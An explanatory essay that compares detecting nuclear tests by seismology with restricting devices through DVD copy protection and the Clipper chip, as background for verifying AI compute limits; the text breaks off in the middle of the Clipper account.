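# Why detecting physical events proved easier than restricting general-purpose computation

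## Detecting an event and restricting a machine: terms and cases

A government can enforce a rule about a technology by watching for violations or by having limits built into the machines people use. Watching has worked well for underground nuclear tests, which instruments can detect from thousands of kilometres away. Built-in limits have a poorer record. In the 1990s the United States government tried to keep its access to encrypted telephone calls through a special chip, which was never widely adopted. Film studios tried to stop DVD players from making copies, but a free program defeated the lock within three years. Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) now apply both approaches to large-scale computing, and people who study these proposals disagree about which record is the better guide.

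On 3 September 2017 North Korea set off a bomb under Mount Mantap. Eleven minutes later the waves reached seismometers in Norway, 7,360 km away. *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, by NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs those instruments, puts the magnitude at 6.1 and the yield at about 250 kilotons of TNT. The yield is a rough figure because NORSAR had no reliable yield from an earlier test at the site to calibrate against. *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), by the CTBTO, the Vienna body that prepares the treaty against such tests, reports that more than 100 stations around the world contributed to the analysis, which narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres. The seismic data pointed to a man-made explosion but could not prove that it was nuclear. That proof requires airborne radioactivity, which no station ever found, though North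 Korea had announced the test itself.

DVD players in 1999 held the secret keys that unscrambled the discs, and they sat in the homes of the people the studios wanted to keep from copying films. That September, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms worked out the scrambling method and the keys from a licensed player. They wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambled films so that a computer could copy them, and Johansen posted it on his website. Kaplan (2000), the trial judge when the studios sued a magazine for spreading the program, recounts these events in his opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*.

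### Event detection and device restriction

Event detection means learning that something happened from the signals it gives off, using instruments the observer controls. Device restriction means building a limit into a machine so that it blocks or reports certain uses while in its owner's possession. The two differ in who holds the instrument, whether the watched party has to cooperate, and the consequences of a failure.

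In 2017 North Korea had no access to the Norwegian instruments. Western scientists had seen the importance of this as early as the summer of 1958, when experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a halt to nuclear testing. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account that the CIA later declassified, describes an Eastern proposal to fill gaps in the planned network with existing seismic stations. Scoville judged this impractical because a host country could so easily falsify the records or make an explosion look like an earthquake. The owner of a DVD player is in a similar position to such a host, because they have the whole mechanism and as much time as they want to tamper with it.

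Some methods need more cooperation than others. Seismologists detected the waves from North Korean testing without the country's help. The Geneva plan required much more cooperation. It called for 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, sampling flights in a country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board, and inspections wherever the instruments could not tell a blast from an earthquake, which the experts thought might happen 100 times a year. Without inspections, Scoville writes, nobody could positively identify a deep underground test, even one of high yield, because the tester could always call it an earthquake. So the system that people now cite as the model of detection began as a mixture of remote sensing and measures that states had to permit. A restricted device always needs cooperation, because the manufacturer has to build in the lock and the owner has to leave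 it alone.

Every monitoring system has a detection limit, the smallest event that it finds and identifies with a stated reliability. The Geneva experts expected their network to identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton disturbances but only a small share of one-kiloton explosions underground. Missing a test below the limit does not make the next large one harder to detect, and a tester who learns to muffle a blast still has to muffle each later one. The failure of a lock can spread much further. DeCSS was a reusable break, a defeat of a protection that, once found, works on every unit with almost no further effort. By the time of the trial, Kaplan reports, the studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD in the United States and more than five million American households owned players. Three people working on one licensed player exposed nearly all of those discs, and anyone who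 could download a file could repeat the result without understanding it.

The owners' personal computers also mattered. A player does one job, but a personal computer is a general-purpose computer, which can run any program its owner loads, within the limits of its speed and memory. DeCSS ran on ordinary Windows machines, which could not distinguish a forbidden program from a permitted one. Anyone who wants to restrict a general-purpose computer has to anticipate programs that nobody has written yet.

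### The three historical cases

The joint plan for monitoring nuclear tests dates from the Geneva conference of 1958 and was meant to let each side check that the other had stopped testing. Its distant successor is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and which 71 states signed on the day it opened, 24 September 1996. The treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states listed in its annex have to ratify it first. Its sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is already running. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of 321 planned. The stations detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO counts fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, against more than 2,000 in the five decades before. It is unclear how much of that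 drop is due to monitoring, since the Cold War had also ended.

The Clipper chip was a microcircuit, designed by government engineers, that would scramble telephone calls strongly while leaving the police able to listen. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* announced it as a voluntary programme on 16 April 1993. The government would deposit each device's two keys in separate databases at manufacture and release them only to officials with legal authority for a wiretap. This was key escrow, an arrangement in which someone holds copies of encryption keys so that the state can read messages. The government adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the chip failed within months, after the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get round the police access, but that officials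 kept pursuing escrow in software, with outside companies holding the keys, until about 1997. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed people involved in the policy, place its end around late 1996 or 1997 in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

Copy protection covers the technical measures meant to stop the owner of a player or computer from copying what it plays. Film studios wanted it because digital copies, unlike copies of video cassettes, do not get worse from one generation to the next. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had presented to them, and in early 1997 they began selling discs. Manufacturers could get the keys almost free of charge if they accepted strict security terms and built no digital output that could feed a copier. A US statute also forbids trafficking in tools that defeat such protections, and in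 August 2000 Kaplan ruled that posting the program DeCSS violated it. By then the defendants had responded to an earlier court order by linking to other sites that carried the program.

### Why rules for AI attach to computing hardware

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model, which means running data through it repeatedly and adjusting the numbers slightly each time until its outputs are good enough. Training the most capable models takes thousands of AI accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models) working together in data centres for weeks or months.

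The total is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with fractions. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Later systems have taken more. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an accelerator made by the American company Nvidia, which needs about one kilowatt with its supporting equipment.

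Some rough arithmetic connects the two. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would then finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10<sup>4</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or 29 days, and would draw about ten megawatts throughout, as much as several thousand homes.

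A compute threshold is an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a rule applies. An agreement might forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or require a licence for any site with more than a certain number of H100-equivalents. These rules apply to different things. With the same number of chips, the cluster in the example could stay under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by stopping after a month, or exceed it by running for ten. Wasil and colleagues accordingly treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations, each of which a verifier must be able to detect.

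The usual reason for counting computation is that the most capable models tend to be those with the largest training runs, which makes computation a useful though imperfect proxy for capability. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, gives this reason. Chips also have to pass through a supply chain with narrow bottlenecks, whereas the file that holds a finished model can be as easy to copy as a film. Vermeer (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study that compares AI with nuclear technology and encryption, among others. He finds physical assets far easier to govern than nonphysical ones, and thinks an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if dangerous systems continue to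 need large resources and physical assets that can be monitored. However, he blames the difficulty of governing encryption partly on the collapse of agreement between the government and industry.

A threshold does little unless the parties can check compliance. Wasil and colleagues argue that states might be much more willing to sign rules they can verify. MIRI points out that most accelerator chips that serve a finished model to users can also train a new one, so a state that claims to be doing only the permitted work needs some way to show that it is.

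Three of the proposed tools are central to the comparison with bombs and players. Energy monitoring estimates how much computing a site does from the electricity it draws. Chip tracking records where accelerators are, for instance by timing how long a chip takes to answer a distant server. In attestation, a chip issues a statement about its identity, software or work, signed with a secret key stored inside it. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the suspect's consent. They put location tracking and reporting by chips among those that depend on an agreement about how manufacturers build the hardware.

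### Four views of the record

One explanation is that an explosion sends out signals that nobody can switch off, so outsiders could detect nuclear tests whether or not the tester wanted them to. Another is that no limit built into a general-purpose device will last against an owner who is free to study and alter it. Some advocates of hardware controls reply that AI chips differ from films and ciphers because they are scarce, expensive and useful mainly in large clusters, so restrictions on them could hold where earlier ones failed. A third, political explanation is that the outcomes depended more on who wanted each system, and on how much its designers expected it to do, than on physics or hardware. Jarvis and Martin lend support to this explanation when they name industry's fear of losing world markets as the decisive reason for the end of key escrow.

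## The view that physical signals made nuclear test detection work

A nuclear bomb releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second. If it explodes underground, some of that energy shakes the surrounding rock. People who credit physics with the success of test detection argue that a country cannot hold an underground test without this shaking, that the waves cross its borders, and that they differ from the waves of an earthquake. Copying a DVD at home sends no comparable signal outside the house.

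Much of the public evidence comes from the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), which assessed for the United States how well instruments could detect violations of the ban.

### From the explosion to a location

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits tight against the rock. The explosion melts and deforms the nearest rock and sends out a pulse that becomes seismic waves. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior and include P-waves and S-waves. P-waves are the fastest, and they push and pull the ground along their direction of travel. S-waves shear the ground sideways and move at about 60 per cent of that speed. Surface waves travel near the Earth's surface.

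Seismologists can monitor a large country from outside its borders because body waves weaken only slightly between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from the source. Before the 1990s they relied mostly on stations at these distances, which were good enough while the main task was to check a treaty that capped Soviet and American tests at 150 kilotons. A complete ban also covers tiny explosions, and for those they need stations within about 1,600 km. The nearer stations detect much weaker events, but their records are harder to interpret because the waves have crossed the crust and upper mantle, the most irregular part of the Earth.

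A good station may detect hundreds of signals a day. Analysts and their software first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. They then look for its latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. Each station that recorded the event supplies one equation:

arrival time = time of origin + travel time from the source to the station.

The software starts with an estimated source, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, compares those times with the recorded ones, and adjusts the estimate to minimize the mismatch. The gap between the P-wave and S-wave arrivals at a single station also indicates distance, because it grows the farther the waves travel. If P-waves travel at 8 km a second and S-waves at 4.8 km a second, a gap of 50 seconds means the source is about 600 km away.

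The estimated location is an area, because analysts can misjudge when a faint wave arrived and nobody knows exactly how fast waves travel through every kind of rock. Seismologists reduce the error by studying events whose true position they know. The National Research Council reports that they could narrow the area to 1,000 square kilometres or less for small events in Europe and Asia. That is also the largest area that the test ban treaty would let inspectors search.

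### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Seismologists document more than 600 earthquakes a day, and mining companies set off several million tonnes of explosives a year, so a network that only detected shaking would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

An explosion pushes outwards on the rock in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other. Explosions therefore produce P-waves efficiently, and typical earthquakes put more of their energy into S-waves and surface waves. For large events, seismologists compare the body-wave magnitude (m<sub>b</sub>) with the surface-wave magnitude (M<sub>s</sub>). A shallow earthquake has a larger M<sub>s</sub> than an underground explosion with the same m<sub>b</sub>. This comparison is difficult for small events because their surface waves are hard to detect above the background noise. Seismologists can instead use nearby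 stations to measure the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at high frequencies, which has identified explosions of only a few tonnes in some regions. Depth is also useful evidence, because an event that is clearly more than ten kilometres down is very unlikely to be an explosion.

People still have to choose the threshold that separates explosions from earthquakes. The CTBTO screens out events whose two magnitudes look like those of an earthquake, so that governments can concentrate on the rest. North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009 were nearly screened out under the rule used at the time, and the CTBTO adopted a new one in 2010. Other features of the waves showed clearly that both events were explosions, so the rule's weakness did no harm, but seismologists needed actual nuclear tests to find it.

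To prove that an explosion was nuclear, analysts look mainly for radioactive xenon. Bombs produce a lot of this gas, and because it hardly reacts with anything, it can seep through cracks in the rock for weeks or months. Reactors and medical isotope plants also release xenon, so analysts use the proportions of its isotopes to tell the sources apart. According to the National Research Council, at least half of underground tests near or above one kiloton may release enough xenon for the IMS to detect off-site. For many other tests, instruments could identify an explosion but might never prove that it was nuclear.

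The other sensors mostly detect tests in other environments. Sound carries so well through a layer of the deep ocean that the IMS, with only 11 hydroacoustic stations, can detect explosions of less than a tonne across most of the open sea. Infrasound stations record sound too low for human hearing. They are mainly used to detect explosions in the air, though an underground blast can also produce infrasound by moving the surface. American satellites, which are not part of the IMS, monitor the atmosphere and space for the flash of a bomb. A tester has the best chance of hiding a test underground, which is also the one environment where a 1963 treaty still allowed testing, after the two sides failed to agree on inspections.

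### From magnitude to yield

Past tests connect the size of the waves to the size of the bomb. For hard rock in regions that carry P-waves efficiently, such as eastern Kazakhstan and the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, the National Research Council gives

m<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The scale is logarithmic, so a drop of one unit in magnitude means waves one-tenth as high. In Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the P-waves, the constant is 4.05 instead of 4.45, and the same magnitude therefore indicates more than three times the yield.

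The slope of 0.75 comes from tests of more than about one kiloton, which testers buried deeper as yields increased. Testers are unlikely to vary the depth of very small tests this way. The study therefore uses a slope of 1.0 below magnitude 4, which gives a larger and more cautious estimate of yield for a given magnitude. The last row of the table concerns decoupling, a muffling method that reduced the apparent yield by a factor of about 70 in the best recorded case.

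| Explosion | Apparent yield | m<sub>b</sub> with slope 0.75 | m<sub>b</sub> with slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| 500 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 4.22 | 4.15 |
| 1 kiloton, decoupled by a factor of 70 | 14 tonnes | 3.07 | 2.60 |

The slope hardly matters for the first two rows, but it changes the magnitude of the decoupled one-kiloton explosion by almost half a unit. The better figure there is 2.60, because the event is far below magnitude 4. The formula is approximate even for large tests. For North Korea's 2017 test, which had a magnitude of 6.1, it gives about 160 kilotons, while NORSAR estimated 250.

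### Detection limits and the North Korean tests

The Geneva experts had planned to detect explosions of five kilotons. Half a century later, the National Research Council found that the main seismic stations of the IMS had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere in the world. That magnitude is equivalent to an explosion of 220 tonnes in rock that carries seismic waves well, or 560 tonnes in rock that carries them badly. In Europe, Asia and North Africa the limit was magnitude 3.4, or 90 tonnes in good rock. Where denser regional networks covered the countries that most worried the United States, the limit was about 20 tonnes.

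The CTBTO, which runs the IMS, gives a more cautious figure. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said in a statement that the system can identify events consistent with a nuclear test at yields of about 500 tonnes and above (CTBTO, 2026). The American study counted an event as detected if at least three stations recorded it, which is enough to estimate a location, whereas Floyd was describing identification, which often needs a stronger signal. A single worldwide figure also has to allow for regions where the rock transmits seismic waves poorly.

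The 2017 explosion was North Korea's sixth test since 2006, and the IMS detected all six. The first, on 9 October 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1 and registered at 22 of the system's seismic stations. The formula gives a yield of about 340 tonnes, and American intelligence put it at less than a kiloton. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up radioactive xenon. The second test, in May 2009, had a magnitude of 4.5 and registered at 61 stations, but there were no reports of xenon. The formula gives 1.2 kilotons, and the American estimate was a few kilotons. The next three tests, in February 2013 and in January and September 2016, had magnitudes of about 4.9, 4.8 and 5.1, which the formula converts to roughly 4, 3 and 7 kilotons. The true yields may well have been higher, since unusually deep burial lowers the magnitude.

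This is good evidence that the instruments work, but North Korea was an easy case because it announced its tests, natural earthquakes above magnitude 4 occur there only once every few years, and several IMS stations are within 1,200 km. The 2006 test shows that the network could detect and identify an explosion of less than a kiloton in a region with no history of testing, but none of the six tests shows how it would perform against a country trying to hide its testing.

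The National Research Council calculates that a tester who wants a 90 per cent chance of hiding a single test has to keep its yield to about a third of that at which the network detects 90 per cent of tests. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding all of them falls to 73 per cent for three tests and 35 per cent for ten. In practice it probably falls faster, because seismologists can use the record of one test to search for similar ones in the same area. Observers can also improve detection over time by adding stations, using faster computers and better maps of the Earth's interior, and reanalysing old recordings with new techniques, while the geology the tester has to work with stays the same.

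### Decoupling

A tester can try to muffle the blast by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity instead of packing it against the rock. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, and his co-authors described this method in 1959, the year after the Geneva conference. If the cavity is large enough, its wall stretches and springs back without cracking or flowing. Most of the energy then stays in the cavity as pressure in the hot gas, and the seismic waves are much smaller. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield that seismologists would infer from the waves.

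The method has a rule of thumb, the Latter criterion, according to which the gas pressure on the wall should not exceed half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

p ≤ ½ ρ g h,

where ρ is the density of the rock, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. Salt has a density of about 2,200 kg per cubic metre, so at a depth of 900 metres the limit is 9.7 million pascals, or nearly 100 times atmospheric pressure. The gas pressure is roughly proportional to the yield divided by the volume of the cavity. Twice the yield therefore needs twice the volume, or a greater depth. A five-kiloton bomb at about 900 metres in salt needs a sphere some 73 metres across. Once the wall behaves elastically, further enlargement gains nothing, and the bomb still produces some waves.

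The National Research Council describes the only two nuclear experiments that measured decoupling well. In 1966 the United States set off Sterling, a 380-tonne bomb, in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion. Its seismic waves were as small as those of an ordinary explosion of about five tonnes, a decoupling factor of 72, give or take 8. A calculation before the test had predicted about 125. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The cavity was 74 metres across, too small for full decoupling at that yield, and the factor was only 12 to 15, although computer models adjusted to fit Sterling give 50 to 65. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test at magnitude 4.06, and news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled explosion.

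These results refute the decades-old claim that the method could make a 70-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion. No country could build a cavity big enough to decouple 70 kilotons fully, and the IMS would detect the remaining one-kiloton signal anyway. It is less certain how well a good cavity would hide an explosion of several kilotons. The Azgir test shows that the models overestimate the effect when the cavity is too small, but it did not test the method at full size.

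The evader also needs a cavity. A nuclear explosion can make one in salt, but it has to be 14 to 20 times as powerful as the test the cavity will later hide, so making the cavity reveals the plan. Seismologists know where the larger cavities of this kind are. All eight Soviet ones that could fully decouple an explosion of a kiloton or more are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, outside Russia's control.

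Engineers can instead dissolve the salt with water. They need about seven cubic metres of fresh water per cubic metre of salt, or some 1.4 million cubic metres for the five-kiloton sphere. They must also dispose of the brine secretly, keep the cavity from collapsing, and pump it dry, since an explosion in brine would not be decoupled. Nobody is known to have tested a nuclear bomb in such a cavity. Many countries have no suitable salt where they would need it, and the National Research Council lists the test sites of Russia, China, India and Pakistan among the places without thick enough deposits.

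Hard rock is much more common, but large cavities in it are expensive to dig, and the excavated rock has to be disposed of. Chemical explosions of up to about ten tonnes in hard rock have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40, but no one has tried a decoupled nuclear explosion there. Xenon can escape through the many joints and faults in hard rock, and decoupling makes leaks more likely because the blast no longer melts the surrounding rock.

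Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. A cavity that fully decouples a one-kiloton explosion weakens the signal by a calculated factor of about 70 at low frequencies, 30 at 15 cycles a second and 10 at 25. High-frequency vibrations fade before they reach distant stations, but nearby stations in regions such as western China and North Korea often record frequencies up to 20 cycles a second. Regional networks therefore help both by detecting smaller events and by recording the part of the signal that the cavity muffles least.

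The National Research Council combined the 2010 detection limits with the decoupling factors. The yields below are in kilotons and assume rock that carries seismic waves well. "Distant stations" means the IMS in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America.

| Network and chance of detection | Ordinary test | Decoupled in salt, factor 70 | Decoupled in hard rock, factor 20–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant stations, 90 per cent | 0.09 | 6.2 | 1.7–3.6 |
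| Distant stations, 10 per cent | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Regional networks, 90 per cent | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Regional networks, 10 per cent | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.2 |

The larger figures in the salt column are theoretical, because no country has achieved a factor of 70 at a kiloton or more. Allowing for the practical difficulties, the study concluded that evasion was credible only below a few kilotons worldwide and up to a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored sites. It considered one other trick plausible, hiding a test among mine blasts. Mining companies fire large blasts as a rapid series of small charges, which looks different on a seismogram from a single explosion, and the study thought the trick impractical above 10 to 50 tonnes.

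Decoupling stops being effective at a few kilotons. Below that, it can raise the yield that escapes detection from tens of tonnes to hundreds. A dispute arose in 2026 over a test of about that size.

### The alleged test at Lop Nor

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had held a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to conceal its testing and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the charge completely groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume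 its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others.

The CTBTO first responded that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, gave a time of 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and a magnitude of about 2.75. The same day the CTBTO added that its system had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart and, according to its published coordinates, about 60 km from each other. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The two statements are compatible because the IMS can detect an event without providing enough information to identify it. The treaty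 leaves the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion to the member states.

Liang reports that NORSAR published its analysis two days later. NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the right time, with P-waves that were strong compared with the S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same, particularly when the evidence comes from a single good station. NORSAR also could not fix the location precisely, and it neither confirmed nor refuted the American claim.

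The formula gives an idea of the yields at issue. With the slope of 1.0 that the American study uses for small events,

log<sub>10</sub> Y = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70,

so Y is 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tonnes. That is the apparent yield, and if the explosion was decoupled, the true yield is larger by the decoupling factor. The table also gives the results for the slope of 0.75, to show how much depends on the choice.

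| Assumption | Yield with slope 1.0 | Yield with slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No decoupling | 20 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Hard rock, factor 20–40 | 400–800 tonnes | 110–220 tonnes |
| Salt, factor 70 | 1,400 tonnes | 380 tonnes |

A decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes would therefore fit the reported magnitude. This is weak support for the accusation, because the calculation assumes that there was an explosion. It also applies the formula to yields well below those of the one-kiloton tests it is based on, and its hard-rock factors come from chemical blasts of at most about ten tonnes. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would double or halve every figure in the middle column.

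Outside analysts have not been able to settle the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched several earthquake databases and found no event at the site that day. The nearest candidate, a magnitude 4.1 event, was about 200 km away. They stress that the site is large and that China could have tested elsewhere on it, or in the same tunnels without visible signs. They describe the area as geologically suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Its suitability is doubtful, because the National Research Council found that Lop Nor has no salt thick enough for decoupling, and Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. If there was a decoupled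 test, the hard-rock row of the table probably applies.

Better analysis of the old recordings could still help. In waveform cross-correlation, a computer compares the record of a known event with new or archived data, looking for a match. This can reveal signals too faint for the usual methods. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which suggests that this method might let the IMS detect explosions of a few tens of tonnes or less at known test sites. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applies it to the disputed day. He allows that the event may have been too small for the IMS, that the data centre in Vienna may have missed it, or that it may never have happened. He is also more pessimistic about decoupling than the American study was, and writes that the system's detection limit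 is too high to catch weapon-sized explosions in cavities.

An inspection might have produced firmer evidence. The National Research Council thought inspectors with free access and an accurate location for the suspected test would probably find traces of any test above about 100 tonnes. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and it still lacks nine of the required ratifications. The radioactive gases that make a recent test easiest to prove would also have faded within months of June 2020.

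The United States has since tried to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. Its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose on 30 September 2026, as Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*. More such data could make faint signals easier to interpret. If China did explode a device in 2020, it could not stop the waves from reaching foreign seismometers, but they were so weak that a small earthquake could also explain them.

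## The view that a general-purpose device cannot be held against its owner

Many programmers and digital-rights campaigners conclude that limits built into a DVD player or a computer will eventually fail, because the owner can open the device, watch it run and try again after every failed attempt to break them. They argue that the device has to contain the secret the limit depends on, so a determined owner can find it. Once one owner has done so, all the others can use the result. Owners can also avoid the limit by switching to another program or machine. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the unwanted ones, because it would have to recognise those programs by what they do.

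### The key inside the player

Encryption normally protects a message from eavesdroppers, who cannot read it without the key that the sender and recipient have. Copy protection is a harder use of encryption because the customer who receives the film is also the person the studio wants to stop from copying it. Customers would not buy a disc they could not decrypt at home, so the player has to hold the key.

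The studios' security terms bound the manufacturers of DVD players but not the people who bought them. Johansen and his two partners took the keys from a software player for Windows. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Kaplan's ruling against the magazine and wrote that the trial evidence suggested Johansen wanted to watch discs on Linux, a rival operating system which had no licensed player. If so, the restriction gave him a reason to break it even if he did not want to copy films.

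The DVD system used keys of only 40 bits, which made it weak. Its successor for high-definition discs, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used a well-tested cipher with 128-bit keys, which are far too long to guess. Attackers instead ran licensed player programs on their own computers and read the keys from memory, where the programs had to put them to show a film. In February 2007, one key obtained this way opened every AACS disc released until then.

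The designers of AACS expected keys to leak and made them revocable, so that new discs would not play with leaked keys. In April 2007 they revoked the keys of two player programs, whose users had to install an update to watch new films. Attackers defeated the next version on 17 May, five days before the first films that used it went on sale. They defeated a later version on the day of its release in August 2008, but another, introduced about a week later, lasted until the following March. Revocation could not keep the keys secret, but it limited how long each leak exposed new films, and some of those films had months of protection.

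### Why one break is enough

A lock on a mass-market product has to withstand all of its owners at once. If each of *n* owners independently has a chance *p* of breaking it and publishing the method, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose that one owner in a million has the skill and patience to break a device's restrictions. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is 99.3 per cent among the five million American households that owned DVD players at the time of Kaplan's trial, and 0.1 per cent among a thousand owners. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but the calculation shows how much this chance depends on the number of devices and on who can buy them.

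*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, calls a protection system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if a break can be reused, and strong if attackers have to start again with each device. Its example of a weak system is the one used on DVDs. DeCSS spread around the world on websites and T-shirts despite the law. According to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, hundreds of sites had posted it by the end of 1999, and the studios' letters demanding its removal had only partial success.

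Making every device different would not have stopped people from copying the films, because an unlocked film is as easy to copy as any other file. Biddle and colleagues assumed that some users of any widely distributed work will be able to copy it, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them to each other. They argued that these conditions produce a "darknet", their term for all the ways people share digital works without permission, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. One expert with an unlocked copy can then supply everybody else. A company that sells locked songs also has to compete with free copies that are more useful than its own. They therefore advised sellers to compete on convenience and price, and warned that stronger locks might reduce sales.

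The engineers thought the law could still reach the darknet. Lawsuits had effectively closed Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, because it kept a central index of songs. The networks that replaced it had no central index, but a small fraction of their users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify those people. If legal pressure broke up the global networks, students and families would still copy discs for each other, but more slowly. The engineers wrote that even a weak lock would be highly effective if groups were completely isolated, because a break in one group would never reach another. The damage a break does therefore depends partly on how well connected the people who want it are.

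The engineers also limited their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and expressly left out military and industrial secrets. They considered goods sold to corporations less threatened, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. Unlike a copied film, a file that unlocks a processor is useful only to someone who has the processor, even though it can spread as easily as DeCSS did.

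### Replacing the part that enforces the rule

Some owners never need to find a secret, because they can replace the component that enforces the limit. Around 2002 the US Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers build copy protection into digital devices. One method was to put a hidden mark in each film or song and require every player to detect it and enforce its restrictions. Biddle and colleagues thought this hopeless on personal computers. The owner could replace a software detector with other software. If the detector was built into the hardware, attackers would find its key or learn to strip the mark, making the hardware ineffective within days, though buyers expected to keep it for years. Customers would also prefer devices without a detector, so only a legal requirement could bring players with one into general use.

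The American government faced the same problem with key escrow in the Clipper chip, which nobody had to use. Nvidia cited that episode in 2025 when it argued against building kill switches into its chips.

### How Clipper worked and where it failed

Clipper used Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept secret. Before two chips could begin a call, they exchanged a block of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, gives its contents:

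| Part of the block | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | told the police which chip had made the call |
| Key for the current call, encrypted with the chip's own unit key | 80 bits | let the police unscramble the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | let the receiving chip test whether the block was valid |

Another key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block. Police with a warrant would record the block along with the call, decrypt it with the common key and read the serial number. The two agencies that held the shares of that chip's unit key would then release them, and the police could combine the shares to recover the key for the call and listen. Because the unit key was split, no single agency could decrypt anyone's calls.

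The scheme failed if a caller could use the cipher without sending a block that the police could use. To prevent this, a receiving chip would not unscramble anything until it had a block that passed its test. But the chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the police could use the encrypted part. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, so a worthless block had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A computer could keep trying blocks until one passed. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, found this gap in 1994.

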